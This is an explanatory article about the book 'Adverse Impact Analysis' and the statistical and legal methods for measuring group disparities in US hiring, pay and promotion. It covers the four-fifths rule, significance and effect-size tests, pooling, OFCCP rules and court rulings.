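# Adverse Impact Analysis: Understanding Data, Statistics, and Risk, edited by Scott Morris and Eric Dunleavy

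## What is the book, and what does it measure?

Adverse impact is the size of a difference between groups in an employment outcome. The groups might be men and women, or Black and white applicants, and the outcome might be a job offer, a promotion, a salary or a dismissal. In the United States, a large difference can lead to a federal investigation or a lawsuit, so employers, government agencies and courts need ways to measure it. *Adverse Impact Analysis* (Routledge, 2017), edited by the psychologists Scott B. Morris and Eric M. Dunleavy, is an 18-chapter guide to those methods.

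Morris is a professor of industrial-organizational (I-O) psychology at the Illinois Institute of Technology. I-O psychology is the study of people at work, including how employers select them. Dunleavy directs the personnel selection and litigation support group at DCI Consulting, a firm that works with federal contractors. The book has more than 30 chapter authors, according to DCI's announcement, *DCI's Dr. Dunleavy Helps Publish Book on Adverse Impact*.

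The book has four parts. Two introductory chapters cover the basic idea and the employment records that analysts use. The next six chapters deal with selection decisions such as hiring, and four more deal with promotion, pay and layoffs. The last six include the views of plaintiffs' lawyers Cyrus Mehri and Michael Lieder and employers' lawyers David Bennet Ross and Gina Merrill. *Thoughts from an EEO Agency Perspective* (2016), by Richard Tonowski, covers cases involving the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law.

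Earlier books covered discrimination lawsuits, statistics in court and the basics for practitioners. Morris and Dunleavy argue in their opening chapter that none of them treated the measurement of adverse impact in depth and across disciplines, and they call theirs the first edited volume devoted solely to it. The book is for psychologists, labor economists, statisticians, lawyers and human resources staff who measure adverse impact or argue about it.

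The editors gave the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology a more practical account of the book's origin, reported in Ruland's *Department of Labor Relies on SIOP Members for Adverse Impact Guidance*. They had spoken about adverse impact to large audiences at the society's annual conference for several years, and the same problems kept coming up. Dunleavy attributed this to changes in work since the federal regulations and the standard reference texts came out. Morris thought that scientific thinking and compliance practice had diverged, and that few psychologists appreciated how messy personnel data can be.

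The claim of a gap has some independent support, though Dunleavy co-wrote that source too. In 2010 a nonprofit research group, the Center for Corporate Equality, surveyed about 70 specialists on how they would handle common problems in these analyses, and 45 of them then met for two days at Georgetown University. The resulting *Technical Advisory Committee Report on Best Practices in Adverse Impact Analyses* (Cohen, Aamodt and Dunleavy, 2010) described a field with little guidance, in which professionals inside the same organization often disagreed about how to run an analysis. Cohen, Aamodt and Dunleavy all later wrote chapters for the book.

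### A statistic and a legal theory

*Adverse Impact Analysis* distinguishes adverse impact, a statistical result, from disparate impact, a legal theory under which a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful without proof of intent. Many people use the two terms as synonyms.

The distinction matters because the same statistic has several uses. A plaintiff may offer it in a disparate impact case against a test. It can also be evidence in a "pattern or practice" case, which may allege that an employer deliberately and routinely discriminates. An employer that hasn't been accused of discrimination may calculate it every year to monitor its hiring.

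A disparity between groups does not by itself prove discrimination. Morris and Dunleavy base this on research into hiring. Racial, sex and age groups differ in their average scores on many of the characteristics employers look for and the tools that measure them, even when the employer chose those characteristics and tools to fit the job. These differences can lead to different hiring rates, so the editors conclude that even without discrimination, differences between groups are "likely the norm and not the exception".

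If gaps can appear with or without discrimination, an analyst can't tell from a gap alone whether the employer discriminated. But this argument gives employers limited protection, because disparate impact theory covers neutral practices such as a test on which groups score differently. The employer may have to explain the disparity and defend the test, however innocent the motive. Morris and Dunleavy note that without a measurable disparity, applicants will usually find it difficult to challenge a selection tool.

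The legal background is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars employers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It protects men and white people as well as women and minorities, so either group in a comparison may be the disadvantaged one. The Supreme Court established the disparate impact theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high school education and minimum scores on two aptitude tests for work outside its lowest-paid department. *A Primer on Adverse Impact Analysis* (Colosimo, 2010) recounts that the Court found these requirements disqualified Black workers at a substantially higher rate and were not a reasonable measure of job performance. The plaintiffs did not have to prove that the company meant to discriminate.

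A disparate impact case now has three steps, which the summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano*, decided in 2009, lists with their places in the statute:

1. The plaintiff shows that a practice has a disproportionately adverse effect on a protected group.
2. The employer may answer that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
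3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused an available alternative with less disparate impact that would also meet its legitimate needs.

Adverse impact analysis belongs mainly to step 1. Step 2 calls for validation, which is research showing that a selection procedure measures or predicts what the job requires.

The EEOC, the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice turned these ideas into rules in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). According to OPM, the federal personnel office, the Justice Department called the Guidelines unlawful in June 2026. They covered any procedure that an employer used as a basis for an employment decision, from a written test to an interview, but not recruitment. A procedure with an adverse impact on a race, sex or ethnic group counted as discriminatory unless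 the employer had validated it or could otherwise justify it under federal law. An employer conducting a validity study also had to look for suitable alternatives with less adverse impact. A procedure without adverse impact needed no validation, so whether an employer had to validate a procedure could depend on how adverse impact was measured.

### From a table to a ratio

The basic tool is a 2×2 table, which crosses two groups with two outcomes. David Cohen, David Fortney and Emilee Tison devote the book's third chapter to it. For example, the table might show that 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied to a company, which hired 300 of the men and 250 of the women.

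| | Hired | Not hired | Applicants | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 30% |
| Women | 250 | 750 | 1,000 | 25% |

The selection rate is the percentage of a group's candidates that the company selects. Here it is 30% (300/1,000) for men and 25% (250/1,000) for women. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the comparison group, usually the group with the highest rate. In this case it is 25/30, or 0.83, which means women got jobs at 83% of the rate for men.

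The EEOC and the other agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 to judge such ratios. Under the rule, they would generally regard an impact ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, and would generally not regard a higher one that way. The company narrowly passes at 0.83. Four-fifths of the men's rate is 24%, or 240 women, so the company would have failed if it had hired eleven fewer women and the same number of men.

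When there were more than two groups, the agencies compared each group's rate with the highest group's rate. The EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, which the agencies issued in 1979 to explain the Guidelines, describes a hypothetical employer that hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The impact ratios for the last three groups are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so the rule indicates adverse impact only for American Indians.

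The agencies called this a rule of thumb for keeping their attention on serious discrepancies. It could not establish whether an employer had broken the law, and it could mislead in either direction. In one of their examples, an employer hires 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women. The rates are 15% and 10%, and the ratio of 0.67 clearly fails the rule, but four hires are too few to support any conclusion. In another, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The ratio is 0.75, but if the employer had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the Black selection rate would have been higher than the white rate.

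The opposite error, missing adverse impact, can occur when an employer rejects very few applicants. The agencies gave the hypothetical example of a rule against hiring anyone with an arrest record, which would disqualify 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of non-Hispanic white applicants. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so the impact ratio is 0.94, well above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. But Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be rejected. The agencies said they would treat this as adverse impact because the numbers were large and the difference was statistically and practically significant. The company with 2,000 applicants is also too large for the four-fifths rule to settle the question. Under the agencies' answers, its ratio of 0.83 would call for a test of statistical significance, which checks whether chance alone could easily produce such a gap.

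### Who counts as an applicant, and who as selected

The 1,000 men and 1,000 women are given in this example. In practice, someone has to decide who belongs in the table, and that decision can change the ratio a lot.

In 1979, the agencies defined an applicant as a person who has indicated an interest in being considered, on a form or aloud, depending on the employer's practice. The EEOC later called this definition broad in a letter. The experts of 2010 settled on a narrower one, which Cohen and Dunleavy explained in an interview, HR Daily Advisor's *CCE Offers Report on Adverse Impact Analyses*. To count as an applicant, a job seeker must express interest in an open position, follow the employer's rules for applying, meet the basic qualifications, be considered, and not withdraw.

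Both definitions leave out people who withdraw, because an employer cannot hire or reject someone who is no longer interested. Colosimo would also leave out a person who fails to turn up for an interview. Whether to count people who turn down an offer is a similar question. The table below keeps the same 300 men and 250 women on the payroll throughout, and changes only what happened to some of the others and how the analyst counts them.

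| Who is in the table | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who applied | 300/1,000 = 30.0% | 250/1,000 = 25.0% | 0.83 |
| 50 men and 200 women withdrew; leave them out | 300/950 = 31.6% | 250/800 = 31.3% | 0.99 |
| 200 men and 50 women withdrew; leave them out | 300/800 = 37.5% | 250/950 = 26.3% | 0.70 |
| 10 men and 50 women declined offers; leave them out | 300/990 = 30.3% | 250/950 = 26.3% | 0.87 |
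| 10 men and 50 women declined offers; count them as selected | 310/1,000 = 31.0% | 300/1,000 = 30.0% | 0.97 |

So the same workforce can come from a process with almost no disparity or from one that fails the four-fifths rule.

Colosimo recommends counting a declined offer as a selection. This seems right if the aim is to measure the employer's decisions, because the employer did choose the applicant. An expert answering a reader's question for Circa, a compliance vendor, suggests running two analyses, one of offers and one of hires that leaves out the people who declined. The expert had seen cases in which women or minority applicants turned down several offers before the job went to a white man, so counting only hires would make the employer's decisions look worse than they were.

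Withdrawals are less straightforward because an employer can cause them. If 200 women withdraw after hearing about a requirement that deters women in particular, dropping them from the table removes the people the requirement affected. The agencies wrote that such a requirement might need justification, and that even a ratio above 0.80 could amount to adverse impact if an employer's actions had disproportionately discouraged one group. They also wrote that a ratio below 0.80 might not count as adverse impact if a special recruiting program had brought in an unusual pool of women or minority candidates and so lowered their selection rate.

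The condition about basic qualifications can hide even more. Suppose that the 50 men and 200 women in the table's second row had failed a minimum height requirement instead of withdrawing. If the analyst treats height as a basic qualification, these people do not count as applicants, and the ratio is again 0.99. But the requirement is itself a selection procedure. It passes 95% of the men and 80% of the women, a ratio of 0.84. The ratios of successive steps multiply, so the ratio for the whole process is 0.84 × 0.99, or 0.83. Nearly all of the disparity comes from the height requirement, which the analysis excludes. In *Griggs*, the disputed requirements were a diploma and two test scores, so an analysis limited to people who met them could not have measured their effect.

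The Guidelines dealt with part of this problem. The agencies looked first at the total selection process and normally examined its separate steps only if the total showed adverse impact. The company in this example passes overall, so the agencies would usually have stopped there. They made an exception for procedures, such as height requirements, that courts had generally found unrelated to the job in similar circumstances.

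Smaller choices also affect the count. The experts of 2010 agreed that a person who applies several times should usually count once. They advised employers not to guess the sex or race of applicants who do not state it, but disagreed on whether employers should fill it in after meeting the applicant. Colosimo advises employers to record in detail why each applicant left the process. Without those records, nobody can tell which row of the table describes the company.

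The book also covers promotion, pay and layoffs, where a simple table of applicants and hires is often not enough. Here analysts use regression and other statistical models. Regression estimates the difference that remains between groups after allowing for factors such as experience and type of job.

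## How does the book judge whether a difference is real and large enough to matter?

The company with 2,000 applicants hired 30% of the men and 25% of the women. An analyst still has to decide whether luck could easily have produced that gap (statistical significance) and whether it is big enough to matter (practical significance). A gap can meet one standard without meeting the other, and *Adverse Impact Analysis* covers each in its own chapter. Scott Morris wrote the fourth, on significance testing, and Fred Oswald, Eric Dunleavy and Amy Shaw wrote the fifth, on practical significance. The sixth, *When and why do different indices lead to different conclusions* (2017), is about conflicts between the measures.

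### Could chance explain the gap?

The usual tool is the two-sample z-test. The analyst supposes that men and women had the same chance of getting a job, works out how far apart their selection rates would typically fall by luck, and divides the actual gap by that amount:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. The company hired 550 of 2,000 people, so p is 0.275. The numerator is 0.05 and the denominator is about 0.020, so z is 2.50. If sex had no effect on hiring, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur about 1.2% of the time.

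By convention, a result is significant when that figure, the p-value, is below 5%, which corresponds to a z of 1.96. Lawyers usually round this to "two standard deviations". The legal source is *Castaneda v. Partida*, a 1977 jury selection case in which the Supreme Court wrote that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations in a large sample would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random. OFCCP, the Labor Department office that oversees federal contractors, relied on that passage in its *Nondiscrimination Obligations of Federal Contractors and Subcontractors* (2020).

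The test counts gaps in both directions. A one-sided test that looks only for harm to women would detect it more often. But Morgan (2010) points out in *Statistical Significance Standards for Basic Adverse Impact Analysis* that a one-sided test would be inconsistent with Title VII, which also protects men.

The result depends heavily on the number of applicants:

| Men hired | Women hired | Impact ratio | z | p-value |
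|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 of 1,000 | 250 of 1,000 | 0.83 | 2.50 | 1.2% |
| 30 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 43% |
| 6 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0.50 | 1.14 | 26% |

The first two employers have identical rates and pass the four-fifths rule, but only the larger one has a statistically significant disparity. The smallest employer fails the rule badly, but chance alone would produce a gap like that about a quarter of the time.

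The second and third rows don't show that these employers treat men and women alike, because a significance test can miss a real difference. If an employer's long-run hiring rates are 30% and 25%, a z-test with 100 applicants of each sex would detect the difference only about one time in eight. With 1,000 of each, it would do so about seven times in ten. Collins and Morris (2008), in *Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small*, compared several tests and found that all of them were prone to missing real differences in small samples, so they concluded that significance testing has limited value in such cases.

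### Fisher's exact test

The z-test relies on an approximation that becomes inaccurate when samples are very small. The traditional substitute is Fisher's exact test. According to Morgan, OFCCP used it for pools of fewer than 30 applicants with fewer than five people in each subgroup. Colosimo notes that some statisticians prefer it for samples of any size.

Suppose an employer has 20 male and 20 female applicants and hires eight of the men and two of the women. Fisher's test treats the ten jobs as prizes in a lottery among the 40 applicants. Men would win eight or more prizes in 3.2% of such lotteries, and women would do so in another 3.2%. The p-value is the sum of these two chances, which is 6.5% when added before rounding, so the disparity is not significant. The z-test gives a p-value of 2.8% for the same data, which is significant.

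Experts disagree about which answer to believe, partly because the lottery assumes that the number of jobs was fixed in advance. This is reasonable if the employer had ten vacancies, but less so if the employer gave a test with a pass mark, since nobody knew beforehand how many people would pass. Some statisticians prefer a model that lets the total vary in that case. Graham Upton recommended such a model in 1982 but had come to agree with Fisher by 1992.

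The other complaint is that Fisher's test is too cautious. Ten jobs can only be divided in whole numbers, so the p-value jumps from 6.5% for an 8–2 split to 0.8% for a 9–1 split. An analyst who means to accept a 5% risk of a false alarm therefore accepts only 0.8%, and misses more real disparities.

Collins and Morris advised against Fisher's test for this reason, and found that the ordinary z-test did reasonably well except in extremely small samples. In *Using Lancaster's Mid-P Correction to the Fisher's Exact Test for Adverse Impact Analyses*, Biddle and Morris (2011) proposed a compromise that counts only half the probability of the exact result observed. In the 8–2 example, this "mid-p" value is 3.7%. In their simulations, the corrected test outperformed Fisher's across a wide range of typical conditions. It also controlled false alarms better than the z-test in very small samples, though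 it sometimes missed slightly more real differences.

*Power and errors in adverse impact indices* (Switzer, Roth and Rosopa, 2016) compared eight measures and found none that worked well everywhere, but Fisher's test and a z-test with a continuity correction performed adequately most often. The corrected z-test is mathematically equivalent to one that Collins and Morris had advised against. Collins and Morris concentrated on small samples, which may explain part of the disagreement. A test that raises fewer false alarms will also miss more real disparities, so employers have reason to favor it and rejected applicants have reason to oppose it. Morgan expected uncorrected Fisher's tests to produce the fewest false positives in the vast majority of situations, and expected federal agencies to keep using them.

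The choice of statistical test hardly matters for large pools, but with a small pool, an analyst who runs several tests can often decide the result by picking which one to report. It is therefore safer to choose the test before looking at the data.

### How large is large enough?

A statistically significant difference can still be small. Measures of practical significance describe the size of the difference, and their values for the company with 2,000 applicants are as follows.

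- **Difference in rates.** This is 30% minus 25%, or 5 percentage points.
- **Shortfall.** At equal rates, 275 of the 550 hires would have been women. The company hired 250, so the shortfall is 25.
- **Odds ratio.** The company hired 300 men for every 700 it rejected, and 250 women for every 750. Dividing the first fraction by the second gives 1.29. A value of 1 would mean no difference.
- **Cohen's h.** This is the difference between the two rates after converting each to 2 × arcsin(√p), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. It comes to 0.11. The psychologist Jacob Cohen's rule of thumb calls 0.2 a small effect.
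- **The flip-flop check.** The analyst replaces hired men with rejected women, one at a time, until women have the higher rate. Here it takes 26 swaps. OFCCP cites a 2007 administrative decision that enforcement is generally inappropriate when a single swap would reverse the result.

Flip-flop rules come in several versions. Six swaps would make this company's disparity statistically insignificant, although women would still have the lower rate.

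Oswald, Dunleavy and Shaw warn, in a passage OFCCP quotes, that the impact ratio can make a small difference look large. An employer that hires 5% of one group and 3.5% of another has a ratio of 0.70, well below four-fifths, although the gap is "a mere 1.5% difference in selection rates". In the agencies' arrest-record example, the rates are 96% and 90%, so the ratio is 0.94, above four-fifths, although the gap is larger, at 6 percentage points. The table compares these cases with the original company, assuming 1,000 people in each group.

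| Measure | 30% and 25% | 5% and 3.5% | 96% and 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Difference in rates | 5 points | 1.5 points | 6 points |
| Shortfall | 25 | 7.5 | 30 |
| Odds ratio | 1.29 | 1.45 | 2.67 |
| Cohen's h | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Swaps to reverse the gap | 26 | 8 | 31 |

The impact ratio ranks the middle case as the worst and the arrest-record rule as the mildest, while the difference in rates reverses the order. The odds ratio takes account of rejections as well as hires, so it registers the disparity under the arrest-record rule, but it also ranks the 1.5-point gap above the 5-point one. The odds ratio is also hard to explain to a jury. OFCCP cites a standard legal guide to statistics, which acknowledges that the meaning of an odds ratio may be less clear than that of a ratio or a simple difference.

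OFCCP declined to define practical significance in its regulations because the academic literature had no agreed definition. Colosimo recommends using a practical measure, such as the four-fifths rule, together with a significance test. This advice is sensible but doesn't cover what to do when the two conflict.

Murphy and Jacobs (2012), in *Using effect size measures to reform the determination of adverse impact*, proposed that courts start from effect sizes that researchers commonly use. One is d, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. Another is the percentage of variance explained, which here is the share of the variation in who gets hired that is associated with group membership. If these are small, they argued, a group difference should not count as adverse impact, even if it is statistically significant. This would spare employers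 and courts from frivolous claims and let agencies concentrate on practices that truly discriminate.

The proposal has a sound basis. Rachel Gabbard and Eric Dunleavy, writing for DCI Consulting (2014), warned that even a difference of one percentage point in hiring rates becomes statistically significant in a very large pool. When those rates are near 30%, this takes about 16,000 applicants in each group. A rule based on significance alone would therefore flag almost any large enough employer.

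But a small effect can still harm many people. Suppose an employer has 100,000 male and 100,000 female applicants and hires 30% of the men and 29% of the women. Sex explains only about 0.01% of the variance in hiring, which is negligible by research standards, but women get 500 fewer jobs than they would if the same number of hires were split equally. Even the 5-point gap at the original company explains only about 0.3% of the variance, so a cut-off that sounds modest to a researcher could excuse disparities that most people would notice. One organization that commented on OFCCP's rule objected that requiring practical significance would create an unnecessary barrier to investigating discrimination.

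Statistics can't settle this dispute, because it is about whether the harm lies in each applicant's lower chance or in the number of people who lose a job. The law hasn't settled it either. In *Disparate Statistics*, Tobia describes a split among the federal appeals courts over whether a small impact, such as 1%, is legally insignificant.

### How uncertain is the ratio?

All these methods produce either a yes-or-no answer or a single number. *Evaluating the adverse impact ratio and its associated uncertainty* (2025) instead uses Bayesian statistics to estimate a range of plausible values for the impact ratio and the probability of each.

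A Bayesian analyst starts with a "prior", which describes the values that were plausible before seeing the data, and updates it with the data to get a "posterior". The more data the analyst has, the less the prior matters. Courey and Oswald (2022), in *Communicating Adverse Impact Analyses Clearly*, argue that Bayesian results are easier to put into words. An analyst can say that the true value probably lies in a certain range, which isn't a correct reading of an ordinary confidence interval. People often misread p-values in the same way. Even Morgan explains the 5% convention as a 95% probability that a finding did not occur by chance, but a p-value is calculated by assuming that only chance was at work, so it can't also be the probability of that assumption.

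For each of the three employers in the first table, the approach gives the probability that the true impact ratio is below 0.80. If every hiring rate is assumed equally likely beforehand (the prior), that probability is 29% for the employer with 2,000 applicants, 42% for the one with 200, and 75% for the one with 40. The approach also gives a range that has a 95% chance of containing the true ratio. This range is about 0.72 to 0.96 for the employer with 2,000 applicants and much wider, about 0.5 to 1.3, for the one with 200.

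The 2025 paper applies the standard of proof in civil cases to such results: a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. By that standard, the smallest employer probably falls below four-fifths, although the z-test found nothing significant. This makes small samples usable, but nine hires could then decide the matter. The prior also has a lot of influence when there are so few data, so the paper's simulations use neutral priors as well as weak and strong ones that favor the plaintiff or the defendant. The choice of prior matters little if the conclusion holds under all of them, but otherwise the two sides would have to argue about their assumptions, as they now argue about tests.

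### When should sites be combined?

Analysts with small samples are also tempted to pool data from several sites, jobs or years. According to the Illinois Institute of Technology, Morris and Dunleavy presented recommendations on pooling to the EEOC in March 2016. The book's eighth chapter, by Morris, Dunleavy and Lee, covers the sets of 2×2 tables that such data produce.

Simple addition can go badly wrong. Suppose that an employer has two sites:

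| | Men hired | Women hired |
|---|---|---|
| Site A | 200 of 400 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Site B | 10 of 100 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| Both together | 210 of 500 (42%) | 90 of 500 (18%) |

Each of the two sites hires men and women at the same rate, but the combined figures give an impact ratio of 0.43 and a z of 8.3. This is Simpson's paradox, and it occurs here because most of the men applied to the site that hires half its applicants, while most of the women applied to the site that hires a tenth. Pooling can also hide a disparity that exists at every site.

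The Mantel–Haenszel test, which comes from epidemiology, avoids the problem by comparing men and women only within the same site. For each site, the analyst calculates how many men would be hired if their share of hires matched their share of applicants. At site A, men are 80% of the applicants, so they would get 200 of the 250 jobs. At site B, they would get 10 of the 50. These are the numbers of men the sites actually hired, so the test finds no difference.

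This answer is right only if the applicants chose their own sites. If the employer steered women toward site B, the steering is the problem, and an analysis within sites can't detect it.

The same test can also reveal a pattern that is too faint to see at any one site. Suppose that ten sites each hire 30 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women. Each has a z of 0.79, so an employer that checks them separately will find nothing. At each site, men would be expected to get 27.5 of the 55 jobs, and they got 2.5 more than that, or 25 more across all ten. The variance of the number of men hired at one site is

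(men × women × hired × rejected) / [N² × (N − 1)]

where N is the site's total number of applicants. That is about 10 per site, or 100 for all ten. The square root of 100 is 10, so the combined z is 25/10, or 2.5, about the same as for the single company with 2,000 applicants.

Testing sites one by one can also produce false positives. Even if none of the ten sites treated men and women differently, there would be up to a 40% chance that at least one showed a statistically significant gap by luck.

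A combined result can mislead when sites differ. Suppose one site hires 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, and another hires 20 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Each disparity is significant alone, with a z of 3.1, but the two cancel out when combined, and the Mantel–Haenszel result is again not significant. The Breslow–Day test checks whether the odds ratio differs between sites. The analyst calculates how many men each site would have hired if the combined odds ratio applied there, then measures how far the actual numbers are from those. Here the combined odds ratio is 1, so each site would have hired 30 men, but they actually hired 40 and 20. The test statistic is 19, compared with zero for the ten identical sites. Because it is above the 3.84 needed for significance, the analyst should report these two sites separately.

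Like any significance test, the Breslow–Day test can miss large differences between small sites and flag trivial ones between huge sites. Its result alone therefore shouldn't decide whether to combine the sites' data or analyze them separately.

Howard, Morris and Dunleavy (2017) argue in *Generalizability Versus Situational Specificity in Adverse Impact Analysis* that researchers should look at how much effects vary, instead of classing them as either general or specific to a situation. They were responding to a dispute in validation research about whether a test that predicts performance in one workplace will do so in others. If an employer's odds ratios run from 1.2 to 1.4 across its sites, one combined figure describes every site fairly well. If they run from 0.5 to 3, the average may describe none of them, and the analyst needs to report the spread and look for its cause.

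Deciding which applicants to analyze together also requires knowledge of the hiring process. Gabbard and Dunleavy advise contractors to group people whose circumstances were similar, to match the groups to how the employer makes selections, and not to choose groups that hide a disparity. If one office ranks all the applicants for ten stores, there is a good case for analyzing them together, but if each store's manager hires separately, a combined figure may average over ten different practices.

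## How was the book received, and what legal risk does a disparity carry now?

OFCCP, the Labor Department office that oversees federal contractors, cited the book's chapter on practical significance in 2019 guidance and a 2020 rule. Independent opinions of the book as a whole are harder to find.

A web search found no full independent review of the book, though a subscription journal may have published one. Kyle Morgan, an associate consultant at Aon who did not write for the book, recommended that people in I-O psychology and human resources "have a copy of this book on hand". The quote appears without a source on the publisher Routledge's page for the book, and may come from a longer review. DCI Consulting, where Dunleavy works, also strongly recommends the book. Ruland's article for the I-O psychologists' society quotes only the two editors, and a dozen of the society's members contributed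 chapters. Morris's university, Illinois Tech, then reported on that article in *Book Co-Authored by Psychology's Scott Morris Utilized by Department of Labor*.

Citations by other specialists are somewhat better evidence, because they show which parts people use. *On the Legal Front*, a 2019 column by Tonowski for the same society, refers readers to the chapters on significance testing, practical significance and pay regression, but Tonowski wrote another of the book's chapters. OFCCP had no such connection, so its use of the book is the best sign that outsiders found it valuable, though it relied on only one chapter.

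### From a chapter to a federal rule

The 2019 guidance described practical significance in terms of "meaningful harm to the disfavored group". Morris told Ruland it was encouraging to see compliance reviews catch up with the science. Tonowski pointed out that OFCCP had promised only a "holistic review" using several measures, which left open how it would decide any particular case.

The November 2020 rule was more specific. Before sending a contractor a formal notice of suspected discrimination, OFCCP would generally need numerical evidence of a disparity and a finding that it was practically significant. OFCCP would also need evidence of intent, such as emails or testimony, or, in a disparate impact case, would have to identify the practice that caused the gap. For hiring, it would ordinarily judge practical significance by the impact ratio, using four bands. The examples in the table are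 hiring rates from earlier in this reference.

| Impact ratio | Is the gap practically significant? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | Very unlikely | 96% and 90% (0.94) |
| 0.8–0.9 | Unlikely | 30% and 25% (0.83) |
| 0.7–0.8 | Likely | 20% and 15% (0.75) |
| Below 0.7 | Very likely | 15% and 10% (0.67) |

Three of these employers have the same five-point gap but fall into different bands, because five points is a larger share of a low hiring rate. The employer with a six-point gap, which is the arrest-record example, falls into the mildest band. The federal agencies said in 1979 that they would treat that example as adverse impact.

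OFCCP also set a general minimum gap of three percentage points. If an employer hired 10% of male applicants, OFCCP would generally find practical significance only if it hired 7% or fewer of female applicants. To support the minimum, OFCCP quoted the chapter's warning about the gap between 5% and 3.5%. That warning is a good reason to have a minimum, but it doesn't explain why the minimum should be three points. An employer that hires 2% of male applicants couldn't have a three-point gap even if it hired no women. OFCCP allowed exceptions when hiring rates are very low, but its example, 4% against 1%, already meets the three-point minimum and doesn't need an exception.

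OFCCP considered a pay gap of less than 2% unlikely to be practically significant and a gap of more than 5% very likely to be. It did not define practical significance in the regulation, partly because different cases could call for different measures. The thresholds appeared in the explanation published with the rule, so OFCCP could depart from them.

OFCCP removed the rule's detailed evidence requirements in 2023. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 11246, the 1965 order that barred federal contractors from discriminating by race or sex and gave OFCCP the job of enforcing the ban. OFCCP's duties toward veterans and workers with disabilities rest on separate statutes, which a president can't revoke. Analysts can still use the bands as a benchmark, but the race and sex reviews the bands were written for have lost their legal basis.

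### The lawyers' chapters and *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*

Lawyers for both sides contributed chapters to the book. Mehri and Lieder, who represent plaintiffs, wrote "Addressing the Ever Increasing Standards for Statistical Evidence", and Ross and Merrill, who represent employers, wrote "Disparate Impact, Trial by Statistics". Dunleavy told Ruland that it was "a fascinating exercise" to read the two back to back and see where they agree and disagree.

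Tonowski wrote the 2019 column from inside the EEOC, though the opinions are Tonowski's own. Tonowski notes that federal law doesn't specify how to calculate adverse impact, and that tests of statistical significance have largely replaced the four-fifths rule. In borderline cases, Tonowski suggests comparing the results of several tests and checking how a few more or fewer selections would change them. This approach is more suitable for employers monitoring their own hiring than for lawsuits. Tonowski also criticizes a government agency, OFCCP, for generally expecting employers to validate purchased tests at their own facilities, calling this position "a bit troglodytic".

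The phrase "trial by statistics" resembles "Trial by Formula", which the Supreme Court rejected in *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011). Women who had worked for Wal-Mart wanted to sue over pay and promotions as a single class of about 1.5 million. Store managers had made most pay and promotion decisions at their own discretion. The plaintiffs' statistician found disparities between men and women in region after region, but the Court held that this did not show a common practice, because a few stores could account for a whole region's disparity. It called managers' discretion "the opposite of a uniform employment practice", a phrase that OFCCP quotes.

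The decision affects the kind of pooled evidence the book's eighth chapter covers. In the earlier example of ten identical sites, only the combined figures showed a significant disparity. Those figures are good evidence of a disparity on average, but they don't show which managers caused it. After *Dukes*, an employer will argue that women at ten sites under ten different managers can't sue together. If headquarters had required the same test at all ten sites, the women would have a common practice to challenge.

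*Dukes* was about who may sue as a group, so pooled statistics still have some value as evidence. The Court accepted in 1988 that disparate impact theory can apply to managers' subjective decisions, and *Dukes* left that ruling in place. Unlike private plaintiffs, the EEOC can also sue on behalf of many workers without meeting the requirements for a class action, so private plaintiffs would lose more if the EEOC stopped bringing such cases.

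Pooling can also create a disparity in pay. Tonowski describes a demonstration of this by Cohen and colleagues. Suppose one job pays an extra $2,000 for each year of service and another pays an extra $1,000, with the same scale for men and women in each. In the first job, men average ten years of service and women two. In the second, the averages are reversed. With equal numbers in each group, a regression that assumes the same raise for both jobs would estimate it at $1,500 a year and show men earning $4,000 more than women with the same job and length of service. The $4,000 difference disappears if the analyst allows the raise to differ between jobs.

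### How small a disparity can count?

Federal appeals courts are split over small disparities. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), the First Circuit considered a police department's hair test for drugs. About 1.3% of Black officers and cadets tested positive for cocaine over eight years, compared with just under 0.3% of white ones. The pass rates were about 98.7% and 99.7%, an impact ratio of 0.99. The court held that the difference was enough for the first step of a disparate impact case because it was statistically significant.

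The Second Circuit took a different approach in *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), a case about a written promotion exam. Black candidates passed at about 87% of the white rate, and the difference was statistically significant. The court still found the difference too small to show adverse impact, partly because it would not have been significant if two more Black candidates had passed.

Measured by impact ratio, the disparity in the New York claim, which failed, was much larger than the one in the Boston claim, which succeeded. Comparing failure rates reverses the order, because Black officers in Boston were more than four times as likely as white officers to test positive. An employer's risk therefore depends partly on where it is sued and partly on whether the court compares pass rates or failure rates. OFCCP's 2020 bands would have put the Boston disparity in the mildest category.

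### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aimed to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The EEOC then decided to stop investigating disparate impact. According to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected that employers were increasingly using AI tools that can be biased.

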